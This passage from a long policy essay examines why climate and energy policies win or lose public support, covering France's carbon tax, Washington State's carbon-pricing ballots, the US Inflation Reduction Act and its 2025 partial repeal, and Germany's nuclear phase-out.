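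The two economists used official data on household spending to calculate that 70% of households would gain from this reform, but only 14% of respondents thought that theirs would. Adjusted for household size, the average household would gain €24 a year, but respondents expected to lose €89. Only 17% thought the reform would be effective against pollution and climate change.

Some respondents then received an estimate of whether they would gain or lose, based on their home, heating and driving, and were told that such estimates were right five times out of six. Among those who had wrongly expected to lose, only 12% came to believe that they would gain. Respondents told that they would lose were more likely to accept the estimate, particularly if they already opposed the tax.

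Opponents' expectation that they will lose money could be a cause of their dislike of the tax or a result of it. To separate the two, Douenne and Fabre also described versions of the reform that paid the dividend only to people below a certain income. People with incomes just above those of the poorest third of the population were equally likely to see a version that included them or one that left them out. By comparing these people, Douenne and Fabre estimated that becoming convinced of a personal gain raises the chance of accepting the tax by about 50 percentage points. Becoming convinced that the tax would cut emissions raises it by about 40 points. So beliefs change support, but dislike of the tax also makes people resist good news about it.

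That resistance may be rational. *Yellow vests, pessimistic beliefs, and carbon tax aversion* (2022), the published version of the research, lists distrust and uncertainty as possible reasons alongside motivated reasoning, the tendency to believe what suits one's existing view. Respondents knew that the government had kept most of the money from the real tax, so they had reason to doubt that a new payment would arrive every year. The 70% would have gained from a hypothetical reform, while many protesters who said that the actual tax cost them money were right.

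### Washington State: two defeats and a survival

Washington is a Democratic-leaning state whose citizens can put proposed laws to a popular vote. They have voted on carbon pricing three times.

| Year | Proposal | Price and use of the money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Initiative 732, a new carbon tax | $15 a tonne, rising to $25 in the second year and slowly thereafter; returned mainly through a lower sales tax | 41% for, 59% against |
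| 2018 | Initiative 1631, a new carbon "fee" | $15 a tonne, rising by $2 a year plus inflation; spent on clean energy, forests and affected communities | 43% for, 57% against |
| 2024 | Initiative 2117, to repeal the existing cap-and-invest law | Permits at about $30 a tonne shortly before the vote; spent on transport, clean energy and other projects | 38% for repeal, 62% against |

The economist Yoram Bauman led the campaign for the 2016 measure. He hoped that returning the money through tax cuts would attract conservatives, but few supported it, and several environmental and labour groups refused to back a tax that paid for no climate projects. Those groups largely wrote the 2018 measure, which put the money toward the climate projects they wanted. Opponents spent roughly $31 million against it, about twice what supporters had, and most of that money came from oil companies.

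In 2021 Washington's legislature passed a cap-and-invest law without a popular vote. The state limits total emissions, lowering the limit each year, and large polluters and fuel suppliers must hold a permit for each tonne. The state auctions many of the permits and spends the proceeds. Permits raise fuel prices much as a tax does, but their price changes from auction to auction and isn't shown on receipts. At the first auction, in February 2023, permits sold for $48.50 each. If suppliers passed that on in full, it added roughly 40 cents to a gallon of petrol, about three times as much as the $15 taxes that voters had rejected.

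Washington briefly had the most expensive petrol in the country that summer, and the hedge fund manager Brian Heywood financed an initiative to repeal the law under the slogan "Vote yes, pay less". About 62% of voters chose to keep the law, more than the 57% who voted for Kamala Harris in the presidential election on the same day.

The lower visibility of the price is only one reason for the difference. In 2016 and 2018, voters who disliked the details could simply reject a new policy. By 2024, rejecting the law meant giving up bus services and building projects that it already paid for, which is the shift in the point of comparison that Gustavsson described. Voters saw a notice on the ballot that repeal would reduce funding for transport and clean air, and many lower-income households had received a $200 credit on their electricity bills weeks earlier. The funding advantage had also shifted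 to the law's supporters, who raised about $16 million, far more than the repeal campaign. The oil industry did not repeat its 2018 effort.

### What people say they would pay

Support for climate action looks much stronger in surveys than in these episodes. *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries and found that 69% would give 1% of their income to fight global warming, while 89% wanted their governments to do more. According to Our World in Data, respondents guessed that only 43% of their compatriots would give the 1%.

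For an Ontario household with an income of C$100,000, one percent is C$1,000, more than the C$869 that the government expected the carbon charge to cost the average household there before any rebate. If people had treated the charge as they say they would treat a contribution, most would have accepted it even without the rebate.

However, the survey question leaves out much of what people dislike about a tax, because it names no policy and lets respondents assume that the money will help. For *Fighting Climate Change* (2025), Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues surveyed 40,000 people in 20 countries about particular policies. Support depended mainly on whether people thought a policy would cut emissions, whether it would hurt poor households and whether it would hurt their own. Videos explaining how policies work raised support, but videos that covered only the damage from climate change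 did not. The French respondents of 2019 were pessimistic on all three points, so someone could sincerely offer 1% of her income and still reject the carbon tax.

The amount matters too. Bechtel and Scheve (2013), in *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design*, measured its effect with a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people choose between policies whose features vary at random. Their 8,500 respondents in the United States, France, Germany and Britain compared imaginary climate treaties that differed in their cost to households, how countries shared that cost, how many took part and what happened to those that missed their targets. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could isolate the effect of cost from that of the rest. Raising the average household cost from 0.5% to 1% of GDP cut support by 10 percentage points, as they explain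 in HuffPost's *How Can Countries Make Progress on Global Climate Policy?*

A government can start with a comfortable majority for a carbon tax and lose it by raising the tax on schedule. If support started at 69% for a cost of 1% of income and fell by 10 points with each further half a percent of income, it would be down to 49% at 2%. This is only an illustration, because the two studies asked different questions.

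People also care whether others pay. *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* (2022), a later conjoint study, varied the costs in other countries as well. When Germans' own monthly cost rose from €39 to €77, their support fell by seven points if costs abroad stayed low, but by only about five if other industrialised countries also had high costs, according to ECONtribute, a German research centre. The pessimistic guess of 43% is therefore a problem in itself, because people who wrongly think that their neighbours are unwilling to contribute have less reason to do so themselves.

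None of these respondents had to pay. Andre and colleagues tested their question on 2,000 Americans who could also make a real donation, and those who said they would give 1% donated more. But the donation was voluntary and made only once, whereas drivers have to pay a fuel tax every time they fill up. Survey respondents also answer without anyone campaigning against the proposal.

### The price or the campaign?

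Mildenberger and colleagues think that party loyalty shaped Canadian opinion more than calculations of costs and rebates. By May 2020, 75% of Liberal voters in Ontario supported carbon pricing, compared with 32% of Conservatives. In Saskatchewan the figures were 81% and 13%. Supporters of both parties paid the same rate per litre, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for each person's exposure to the charge. Conservatives were also more likely to remember advertisements attacking the policy and to say that the advertisements had turned them against it.

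Sweden offers some support for this view. It has taxed carbon since 1991, at a rate that has exceeded $100 a tonne for much of this century, and governments of the left and right have kept the tax. Petrol prices are as visible to drivers in Sweden as they are elsewhere. The difference may be that for most of that time neither side made repeal a central promise.

But party politics explains less in France and Washington State. No party backed the yellow vests at first, and politicians of the left and the far right joined in only once the movement was popular. Washington reliably votes for Democratic presidential candidates, yet it twice rejected a carbon tax.

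The economists Soren Anderson, Ioana Marinescu and Boris Shor studied both defeats in *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting at the Poles?* (2019). They estimate that the campaigns reduced support by about 20 percentage points from the level surveys had suggested. Ideology accounted for about 90% of the variation in the vote between precincts, the smallest voting districts, so the partisan explanation seems to fit the differences between precincts. But they found that opposition in the average precinct came mainly from resistance to higher energy prices.

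A visible price is also easier to campaign against. Poilievre's rallies focused for years on petrol and heating bills, and he won that argument when the Liberals abandoned the consumer charge. Only then did he promise to scrap Canada's industrial carbon price too. Governments that want to avoid this fight often subsidise clean energy instead, which hides the cost in general taxation. Heywood's campaign in Washington came closest to testing whether opponents can make a less visible carbon price equally unpopular. The campaign repeatedly told voters that the law was raising petrol prices and still lost, though it had far less money than the other side.

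## Clean-energy subsidies: the US Inflation Reduction Act

A decade before Washington State passed its cap on emissions, Congress tried to pass one for the whole country. The Waxman–Markey bill, sponsored by two Democrats, would have made companies hold tradable permits for their greenhouse gases. It would have cut national emissions to 17% below 2005 levels by 2020 and 83% below by 2050. The House passed it 219–212 in June 2009, according to Drexel University's *Fossil Fuel Industries*. Senate leaders gave up on it in July 2010 without a vote.

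### What lobbying did to the 2009 bill

Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy* describes several setbacks that hit the bill at once. The Democrats lost their filibuster-proof majority after Senator Ted Kennedy died, President Obama put health care first, and the conservative Tea Party movement was growing. Companies also spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill, about 14% of all federal lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010.

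The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode tried to measure how much this lobbying mattered. American firms must report what they spend on lobbying, but those reports do not show how much each firm stands to gain or lose. Meng and Rode therefore used a betting market in which people traded contracts that paid $1 if Congress passed a cap-and-trade law. A price of 40 cents implied a 40% chance of passage. Suppose the price rose to 50 cents while one company's shares fell by 0.3% relative to the stock market. A rise from 0% to 100% would be ten times as large, so investors seem to have expected the law to cut that company's value by about 3%.

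Meng had earlier used this technique to estimate that the bill would reduce the value of listed American firms by $150 billion, or roughly 1%. Skeptical Science's *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds* lists Boeing, Marathon Oil, Walmart and Ford among the expected losers, and General Electric and the Californian utility PG&E among the expected winners.

Firms that stood to gain from the Waxman–Markey climate bill spent more on lobbying than firms that stood to lose, but the losers' lobbying was more effective. EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* reports Meng and Rode's calculation that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%. They valued that 13-percentage-point drop at $60 billion in expected climate damage.

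The 13-point estimate is less certain than the share-price estimates because it depends on a game-theoretic model of lobbying, since nobody can observe what a particular dollar achieved. Meng and Rode also lacked the data to explain why the losers were more effective. By their estimate, the bill would still have had a 45% chance of failing if no company had lobbied.

Climate lobbying in general peaked in the same period. Brulle (2018), in *The climate lobby*, searched federal lobbying reports for terms such as "carbon" and "cap and trade". He estimated that organisations spent over $2 billion on climate lobbying from 2000 to 2016, including $362 million in 2009. Electric utilities spent $554 million over the whole period, fossil fuel companies $370 million and the transport sector $252 million. Together with general business associations, these industries outspent environmental groups and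 renewable energy companies by about 10 to 1.

That ratio overstates the opposition, because Brulle could not tell which side each report was on. Utilities that relied on natural gas tended to lobby for the 2009 bill, while those that relied on coal tended to lobby against it. This illustrates Leone's point about unequal costs and helps explain how the expected winners could outspend the losers. Some companies belonged to both a coalition that supported climate legislation and another that defended coal.

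Brulle also found that lobbying spending rose and fell with climate bills' chances of passing. Members of Congress introduced almost as many climate bills in 2013–14 as in 2009–10, but spending fell by about two-thirds because a divided government was unlikely to pass any of them. An industry may therefore lobby little because it does not yet feel threatened.

### From a price to a subsidy

The Inflation Reduction Act, which President Joe Biden signed in August 2022, relied mainly on tax credits, which reduce the tax a company or household owes. A developer that built a zero-emission power plant could claim 30% of the capital cost, according to the legislative news site Legis1, so a $100 million solar farm could earn a $30 million credit. Other credits paid manufacturers for each battery or solar panel they made in the United States, and gave buyers up to $7,500 towards an electric car.

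A subsidy can close the same cost gap as a carbon price. Suppose wind power costs $50 per megawatt-hour and gas power $40, and the gas plant emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. A carbon tax of $25 a tonne would raise the cost of gas power to $50, while a $10 subsidy would lower the cost of wind power to $40. Under the subsidy, customers still pay $40 and taxpayers cover the rest. The subsidy also gives customers no reason to use less electricity, which is one reason economists prefer the tax.

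The subsidies had an obvious political attraction. *Same old story with a different ending*, a study of leading figures in American climate policy over 12 years, describes the Act as a compromise that encouraged clean energy without punishing fossil fuel interests. The Act did have exceptions, such as a fee on methane leaks, but in Wilson's terms it moved climate policy from entrepreneurial politics towards client politics, where a few firms gain a lot and the many people who pay hardly notice. It still passed without any Republican votes, and the vice president had to break a tie in the Senate.

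The cost was hard to see and predict because Congress had set no limit on how many people could claim most of the credits. Early official estimates put the clean electricity and manufacturing credits at $161 billion and $37 billion over ten years. By January 2025, Mihan and Fankhauser's *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act* cited an estimate of up to $730 billion for all the clean investment incentives. Opponents such as the Washington Examiner, in *The Inflation Reduction Act was built on a lie. Repeal it all*, cited figures above $1 trillion. As the Act produced more clean energy, Congress could save more money by repealing it.

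### Cheaper panels, turbines and batteries

Congress was also subsidising technologies that had become much cheaper since 2009. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that electricity from an average new large solar plant cost about 42 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and 4.3 cents in 2024, after adjusting for inflation. The cost for onshore wind fell from about 11 cents to 3.4 cents. Electricity from the cheapest new fossil fuel plants cost about 7 cents. According to the research company BloombergNEF, battery packs cost well over $1,000 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2010 and $108 in 2025. The cost of a typical electric car's battery therefore fell from more than $60,000 to about $6,500.

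Subsidies helped cause this fall. Germany and other countries paid generously for solar power in the 2000s, Chinese factories expanded to meet the demand, and manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply. The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20% each time total production has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase in production, would bring a $100 panel down to $11. Early buyers lowered the price for later buyers, including those in countries that had paid nothing.

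For solar and wind, then, the relative cost of safety has fallen below zero in many places, if one compares only generation costs. The averages above leave out the storage and transmission lines that a grid relying on solar and wind needs for calm evenings. Their cost advantage is also smaller in the United States, where gas is cheap and tariffs raise the price of imported equipment. In the third quarter of 2026, the price of new North American solar contracts rose by 4.9%, and wind prices were nearly 14% higher than a year earlier, according to pv magazine's *U.S. solar PPA prices rose in Q3* (2026).

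### Building a constituency

Supporters of the Act also hoped that it would build political support for itself, an effect political scientists call policy feedback. A subsidy leads companies to build factories, which employ people and pay local taxes. The companies then lobby to keep the subsidy, and voters reward the politicians who brought the jobs. A legislator who opposed the law at first might defend it once it supported an industry in her district.

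Companies and households invested $289 billion between the Act's adoption and the end of 2024, according to Semafor's *Congress is about to put Biden's climate strategy to the test*. Most of the investment went to districts with Republican representatives, which accounted for around three-quarters or more of announced factory investment in most 2024 counts. These districts often had cheap land and large empty sites.

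The Act also offered larger credits in places that had depended on fossil fuels. Keuzenkamp, Mazza and colleagues, in *Is Place-Based Green Industrial Policy Effective?*, estimate that this bonus more than doubled the chance of a new solar investment in those areas, though from a very low base, and had no effect on wind.

When Republicans won the White House and both houses of Congress in 2024, many observers expected these investments to save the law. Mihan and Fankhauser named 32 House Republicans who might oppose a full repeal. An analyst at the consulting firm Capstone told Semafor in February 2025 that most of the Act's credits, grants and loans would be safe because Republican districts benefited from them. The political scientist Leah Stokes predicted that corporate lobbying would help preserve key credits, according to The Daily Climate's *Republicans weigh clean energy incentives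 as political winds shift*.

### The repeal of July 2025

On 4 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which extended his 2017 tax cuts and paid for a small part of them by cutting the clean energy credits. The cuts to the credits fell unevenly, according to summaries by the Congressional Research Service and two law firms, Foley & Lardner (*ITC and PTC Changes Under the Big Beautiful Bill Act*) and Holland & Knight (2025).

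| Credit | Under the 2022 Act | After July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Buying an electric car | Until the end of 2032 | Ended for cars acquired after 30 September 2025 |
| Home efficiency and rooftop solar | Into the 2030s | Ended after 2025 |
| New wind and solar farms | Phase-out from 2032 or later | Construction must begin by 4 July 2026, or the project must operate by the end of 2027 |
| New nuclear, geothermal and battery storage | Phase-out from 2032 or later | Full credit if construction begins by the end of 2033, with limits on Chinese and other foreign involvement |
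| Making batteries and solar panels | Phase-out from 2030 | Largely kept, with similar limits |
| Making wind turbine parts | Phase-out from 2030 | Ends after 2027 |

Members whose districts had gained from the credits did little to stop the bill. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter asking their colleagues to protect the credits, while 38 signed another calling for full repeal. Of those 38, 28 came from districts at least ten points more Republican than the country, according to Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*. None of the 21 voted against the House's first version of the bill, which passed by a single vote in May. The Senate passed the bill 51–50 with the vice president's vote (Moczulewski, Abouhosah and colleagues, 2025, *One Big Beautiful Bill passed in the Senate*). Only two Republicans opposed it in the final House vote, Thomas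 Massie because of the deficit and Brian Fitzpatrick mainly because of cuts to Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes.

These votes are a crude test of how much members valued the credits, because a Republican who voted no would also have been voting to let the 2017 tax cuts expire and defying a popular president of his own party. The bargaining before the votes is more informative. The House version would have required wind and solar projects to start construction within 60 days of enactment. After pressure from senators including Lisa Murkowski of Alaska and Chuck Grassley and Joni Ernst of Iowa, the Senate allowed a year. Legislators who wanted to protect the credits could get better terms, but they could not or would not block the bill.

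### Factories that won few votes

They felt free to vote yes partly because few voters connected the factories with the law. Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026), in *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, surveyed 5,026 Americans in 2024 and measured how far each lived from new clean energy projects. They compared people within the same state and adjusted for local differences such as infrastructure. The fifth of people who lived nearest a project were about six percentage points more likely to have noticed one than those who lived farthest away, but they were no more likely to say the Biden administration was responsible. The study was too small to detect a slight effect, but it could rule out one larger than about seven points.

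Respondents were more likely to credit their state's governor. Gazmararian and colleagues collected public statements about 327 factory projects and found that governors had commented on more of them than the White House had. Republican governors commented on 59% of the projects in their states and never credited Biden. Companies usually thanked everyone, especially state and local officials. The Act's benefits were almost as hard to see as its costs. Canadians failed to notice a rebate paid to them personally, so it is not surprising that Americans failed to trace a battery factory to a provision of the federal tax code.

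In the Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up?*, the political scientists Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd describe interviews in two counties where Ford was building battery plants. The company had promised 5,000 jobs in Hardin County, Kentucky, and 1,700 in Calhoun County, Michigan. Local leaders welcomed the jobs but credited their state governments. They also thought the plants were safe whatever Congress did. As those who had worked to attract the projects put it, "What we've got, the money we need, it's in place." In December 2025 Ford announced that it would shift both sites away from electric vehicles and lay off many of the Kentucky workers.

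Opponents of the plant in Marshall Township, Michigan, were better organised than its supporters. Most of the future workers did not yet have jobs there or live nearby, while the residents who disliked the project already lived in the area. In August 2024, three of these opponents defeated township board incumbents who had supported the plant.

Bergquist and Shepherd also compared counties that received clean energy factories with similar counties that did not, and found no gain for Kamala Harris in the 2024 presidential election. The Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, found a small gain where federally supported projects were built, but its analysis also covered roads, bridges and semiconductor plants. Neither result suggests that voters would have punished Republican legislators much for cutting the credits. However, the Act provoked no mass protests. *The investment-led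 approach to climate only works if you actually do it*, published on the commentary site Slow Boring, calls this a significant achievement of policy design, since Obama's health care law and many carbon taxes had provoked a backlash.

### Investment since the repeal

The Clean Investment Monitor, a database run by the research firm Rhodium Group and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shows that US clean investment has clearly fallen but not collapsed. It recorded a record $278 billion of investment in clean energy and transport in 2025. Investment peaked in the third quarter, when drivers rushed to buy electric cars before the credit ended, then fell to about $60 billion a quarter and has stayed there. In the third quarter of 2026 it was $59 billion, 22% less than a year earlier and the fourth year-on-year fall in a row, according to the database's *US Q3 2026 Update* (2026). In August,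 Tavarez, Hess and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Investment Monitor*, had reported a rebound to $75 billion in the second quarter, but the later update implies it was about $61 billion.

Investment trends differed widely between technologies. Spending on electric cars was 42% lower than during the previous year's rush. Investment in wind farms fell by 40%, while investment in large solar and storage projects rose by 3%. Wind and solar farms lost the same credit on the same dates, so the repeal alone cannot explain this difference. The administration had also ordered work on offshore wind farms to stop, and wind developers faced permit delays and rising construction costs.

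The repeal's effect on solar power is not yet clear. Developers who began construction before the deadline can still claim the credit, and Rhodium expects record installations in 2026 and 2027 as they finish their projects. From 2030 to 2035, Rhodium projects that the country will add 8 to 52 gigawatts of solar capacity a year, depending largely on the price of gas and the cost of the technology. At the top of that range, annual additions would exceed the 48 gigawatts added in 2025, even without the subsidy.

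Manufacturing shows a similar delay. The number of operating solar, wind, battery and electric vehicle factories rose from 305 in early 2025 to 418 in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Clean Investment Monitor's *The State of US Clean Energy Supply Chains in 2026* (2026). But companies had started many of these factories before the repeal, and new investment in factories was at its lowest since early 2023. Some of that decline would probably have happened anyway. According to the Clean Investment Monitor's *Q3 2026 Update on Global Clean Technology Manufacturing* (2026), worldwide investment in clean technology factories fell by 27% over the same year, and China, which had no such repeal, accounted for much of the drop in battery investment.

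### Did the new industries save anything?

Those who think the feedback failed can point to the speed of the repeal. The wind, solar and electric vehicle industries, the Act's most prominent beneficiaries, lost most of their support within three years. Their investments were concentrated in Republican districts, as the theory required, but the representatives of those districts voted for the repeal because party loyalty and the wish to pay for tax cuts mattered more to them than local factories.

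The more favourable reading rests on the credits that survived. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress’s “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shrink Renewable Energy Investments* (2025) notes that nuclear and geothermal energy kept many of their incentives. Batteries also did well. Trump had campaigned on ending the whole law and Republicans had the votes to do it, so some interest must have defended what remained.

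It is less clear that the Act had created those interests. Nuclear power had Republican supporters long before 2022, as did the carbon-capture credit, which oil companies can claim and which also survived. The best evidence for feedback is the credit for making batteries and solar panels, because Congress created it in 2022 and companies had built factories around it by 2025. Yet many Republicans also wanted those factories in order to compete with China. Wind power fits the theory less well. It supplies more than half of Iowa's electricity, and Iowa's senators won developers more time, but wind still lost both its main credits. Overall, the cuts match Republican preferences among energy sources at least as well as they match where the money went.

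The Act may have had too little time to build support. Bergquist and Shepherd doubt this, at least for the two Ford plants, because Kentucky and Michigan had spent decades trying to attract carmakers to those sites and the federal credits only helped projects already under way. The way Congress wrote the repeal also weakened resistance to it. Drivers who had already claimed the $7,500 credit lost nothing when it ended. A solar developer who started building before July 2026 keeps the credit for that project, and so has less reason to spend money defending it for competitors who have not yet begun.

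## Nuclear power: Germany's phase-out

Germany's exit from nuclear power is the reverse of the climate cases. Voters wanted tight restrictions on a technology, got them over the objections of large electricity companies, and bore a cost that most never noticed. A nuclear plant splits uranium atoms to heat water and drive a turbine. It emits very little carbon dioxide, but a serious accident can spread radioactive material over a wide area, and the used fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years.

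### From Wyhl to the last three reactors

In 1975, 28,000 people occupied the site of a planned nuclear plant at Wyhl, in south-west Germany, and stopped its construction, according to Clean Energy Wire's *The history behind Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2021). After a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, about 200,000 people demonstrated in Hanover and Bonn. Anti-nuclear campaigners helped to found the Green Party in 1980, so their cause, unlike most diffuse interests, had its own party.

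In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and the wind carried radioactive dust over southern Germany. Most Germans came to worry about nuclear power, and no new commercial reactor opened in the country after 1989.

The Greens entered national government with the Social Democrats in 1998. Two years later, the government and the utilities agreed that each plant would close after generating a fixed amount of electricity, based on a 32-year life, with the last closing in about 2022. Parliament wrote the deal into law in 2002 and banned new plants. Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats promised to undo the deal. In 2010, a year after forming a coalition with the pro-business Free Democrats, they extended the lives of seven plants by eight years and the other ten by fourteen.

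That extension lasted only months. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Within four days Merkel's government had suspended the extension and decided to take the seven oldest reactors offline for three months. On 27 March, after 58 years in power, the Christian Democrats lost the state election in Baden-Württemberg, where Wyhl lies, to a coalition led by the Greens. In June more than 80% of the national parliament voted to close eight reactors for good and the other nine by the end of 2022.

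The new law largely restored the timetable of 2002, although many foreign observers called it a panic. Fukushima certainly explains the law's timing. Wilson thought that new policies usually need a dramatic event, and German campaigners had spent 36 years preparing for one. When it came, they already had a party, a majority in the polls and a worked-out plan.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 reopened the argument by cutting off much of Germany's gas. Parliament let the last three reactors run through the winter, until 15 April 2023, according to *The nuclear phase-out in Germany*, a page from BASE, the federal nuclear waste safety office. *Q&A* (Appunn, 2023) reports that about two-thirds of Germans opposed the closure by then. But the operators did not want to continue. They had reassigned staff, ended contracts with suppliers and no longer had enough fuel.

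### Dread and unfamiliarity

By most estimates, coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power, even counting Chernobyl and Fukushima. The American psychologist Paul Slovic studied why people fear some hazards much more than others.

In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked four groups of Americans to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to handguns. The groups were members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a business club and professional risk assessors. Participants gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power the riskiest, while the club members ranked it eighth and the risk assessors 20th.

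The experts' scores closely followed the number of people each item killed in a year, but the other groups' did so only loosely. Lay participants did not think nuclear power killed many people in a normal year, but they were thinking of a disastrous one. Almost 40% gave answers implying more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter gave answers implying at least 100,000. An official American study had estimated that the worst credible accident would kill 3,300 people immediately and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any year. That death toll left out later deaths from cancer, so the gap between the public and the experts was somewhat smaller than it looks.

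Participants also rated each item on nine qualities, such as whether people choose to run the risk and whether it can kill many people at once. Many of these ratings rose and fell together. For example, hazards that people face voluntarily also tended to seem well understood and controllable. The researchers therefore used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few scales underlying a larger set of ratings. They found that two scales could reproduce most of the pattern in the nine ratings.

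In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic described two dimensions of perceived risk, dread and unfamiliarity, drawing on studies that followed the 1979 study and covered more hazards. A hazard scores high on dread if people find it frightening, uncontrollable, catastrophic and likely to kill those it harms. It scores high on unfamiliarity, which Slovic called "unknown risk", if it is new, invisible, poorly understood and slow to show its effects. Nuclear power scores high on both, and in the 1979 study it was at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but participants found them much more familiar and less dreadful. The higher a hazard's dread score, the more people wanted the government to regulate it strictly.

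These are correlations, so people might call nuclear power dreadful because they already dislike it. Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* describes a later American experiment that tests the cause more directly. Respondents supported nuclear power more when they saw only its calculated risks and not its name, so the name itself seems to add to the fear.

Dread alone can't explain the German decision, because Slovic's participants lived in a country that kept its reactors. Germany also had the Greens, fallout from Chernobyl, and an important state election 16 days after Fukushima.

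### A cost that nobody received a bill for

*The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2022), by the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha, estimates what the closures cost by modelling what would have happened without them. The economists used hourly data on German power plants from 2010 to 2019 to train a machine-learning model that predicts how much each plant would generate, given electricity demand, fuel prices, wind and solar output, and the limits of the grid. They then compared its predictions for every hour with and without the closures.

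If the closed reactors would have supplied 8 gigawatts in a particular hour, the model predicts which coal and gas plants burn more fuel to replace them and how much electricity comes from abroad. Adding up the differences over all hours gives the extra fuel, pollution and imports the policy caused.

Coal plants and net imports filled most of the gap. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha put the total cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from deaths caused by local air pollution. The first version of their paper (2019) gave a total of about $12 billion and attributed over 70% of it to these deaths. It estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year, according to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*. The fall from $12 billion shows how much such totals depend on assumptions, especially about how many deaths a given amount of pollution causes and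 the money value placed on each.

Published cost estimates range from roughly €75 to €200 a year per German household, but no household received a bill for it. About 900,000 people die in Germany every year, so 1,100 more deaths is an increase of roughly one in 800. No doctor can tell which patients with heart or lung disease would have lived if a reactor had stayed open. Deschênes's *Out of phase* contrasts these deaths with the risk the phase-out reduced, that of a nuclear accident, which was vivid to Germans who remembered Chernobyl. It cites a 2015 survey in which 81% supported the phase-out. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) similarly points out that road accidents kill more than 3,000 people a year in France, yet plane and train crashes cause more emotion.

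The closures also raised wholesale electricity prices. Consumers paid for this on their bills, but the bills also included taxes, grid fees and a surcharge for renewable energy, so few people could have identified the effect of the closures. Higher prices increased the profits of most electricity producers. This may help explain why the utilities, which owned coal plants as well as reactors, did not oppose the closures more strongly.

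Jarvis and his co-authors conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the likelihood or the cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. To see roughly why, suppose a major accident would cost €300 billion, more than the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima. To justify their cost of €3 billion a year, the closures would have to prevent one such accident every century. Germany had closed about ten reactors by the end of the study, so this is one accident per 1,000 years of reactor operation. The world's power reactors have had two accidents on this scale in about 20,000 years of combined operation, or one every 10,000. At that rate, an accident would have to cost about €3 trillion for the closures to break even.

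### The defenders' replies

Rainer Baake, who helped design the first exit law, told Appunn that critics leave out the law that accompanied it. In 2000 the same government guaranteed payments to producers of wind and solar power so that fossil fuels would not replace the reactors. Renewables grew from 6% of German electricity consumption in 2000 to 46% in 2020, and coal's share of generation fell from 43% in 2011 to 23% in 2020. German demand also helped make solar panels cheap worldwide. If the anti-nuclear movement deserves credit for that, the movement's benefits to the world could well exceed €8 billion a year.

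This is a strong defence of the movement but a weaker one of the 2011 closures. Payments for renewables already existed, and the 2010 extension had left them in place. Jarvis and his co-authors allowed for faster investment in renewables and still found that coal filled much of the gap. Coal's share would probably have fallen faster if the reactors had kept running as well.

A second reply is that the European Union caps emissions from power plants and factories, so if German plants emit more, they need more permits and companies elsewhere have to emit less. This partly answers the climate objection. It does not address the largest cost in the estimate, because soot and sulphur from a German coal plant harm the people downwind even if emissions fall in Poland or Spain.

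Defenders of the phase-out also point to the price of nuclear power. Appunn quotes an estimate of 15.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 4.9 for solar and 4.1 for wind, and notes that the cost of a new French reactor at Flamanville rose from €3.4 billion to more than €19 billion. Construction costs like these are a good reason not to build new plants, but they don't justify closing plants that are already built, as Germany did. Baake's other objection does apply to existing plants. He says that wind and solar need to be paired with power sources that can change their output quickly, while nuclear plants work best at a constant level.

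The most direct reply to the cost estimate concerns the kind of risk involved. Some members of the ethics commission that Merkel appointed after Fukushima held that one cannot simply multiply the probability of a nuclear disaster by its damage, because nobody can set a limit to that damage in space or time. On this view, a country may reasonably pay a great deal to rule such a disaster out. But climate change also has no clear limit in space or time, so the same reasoning would have favoured closing the coal plants first. The nuclear closures also removed only part of the danger, since reactors still operate in neighbouring countries. The president of BASE says that the phase-out has made Germany safer, but that dismantling the plants and disposing of their waste will take many decades.

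### New technologies and entrenched ones

Germany did not agree to end coal power until 2020, and it set a deadline of 2038. Appunn suggests that nuclear power was easier to give up because it was relatively new and had never become firmly established in society. Several German states had mined coal for 200 years. Mines had been the main employer in whole regions, and miners had considerable political influence.

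The general argument is that a society can easily restrict a new technology because few people depend on it yet. Once firms, workers and customers rely on it, a ban takes away something they already have, and they organise to prevent it. The British scholar David Collingridge pointed out the drawback in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While control is easy, nobody knows enough about the harms to say what needs controlling, and by the time the harms are clear, control has become slow and expensive.

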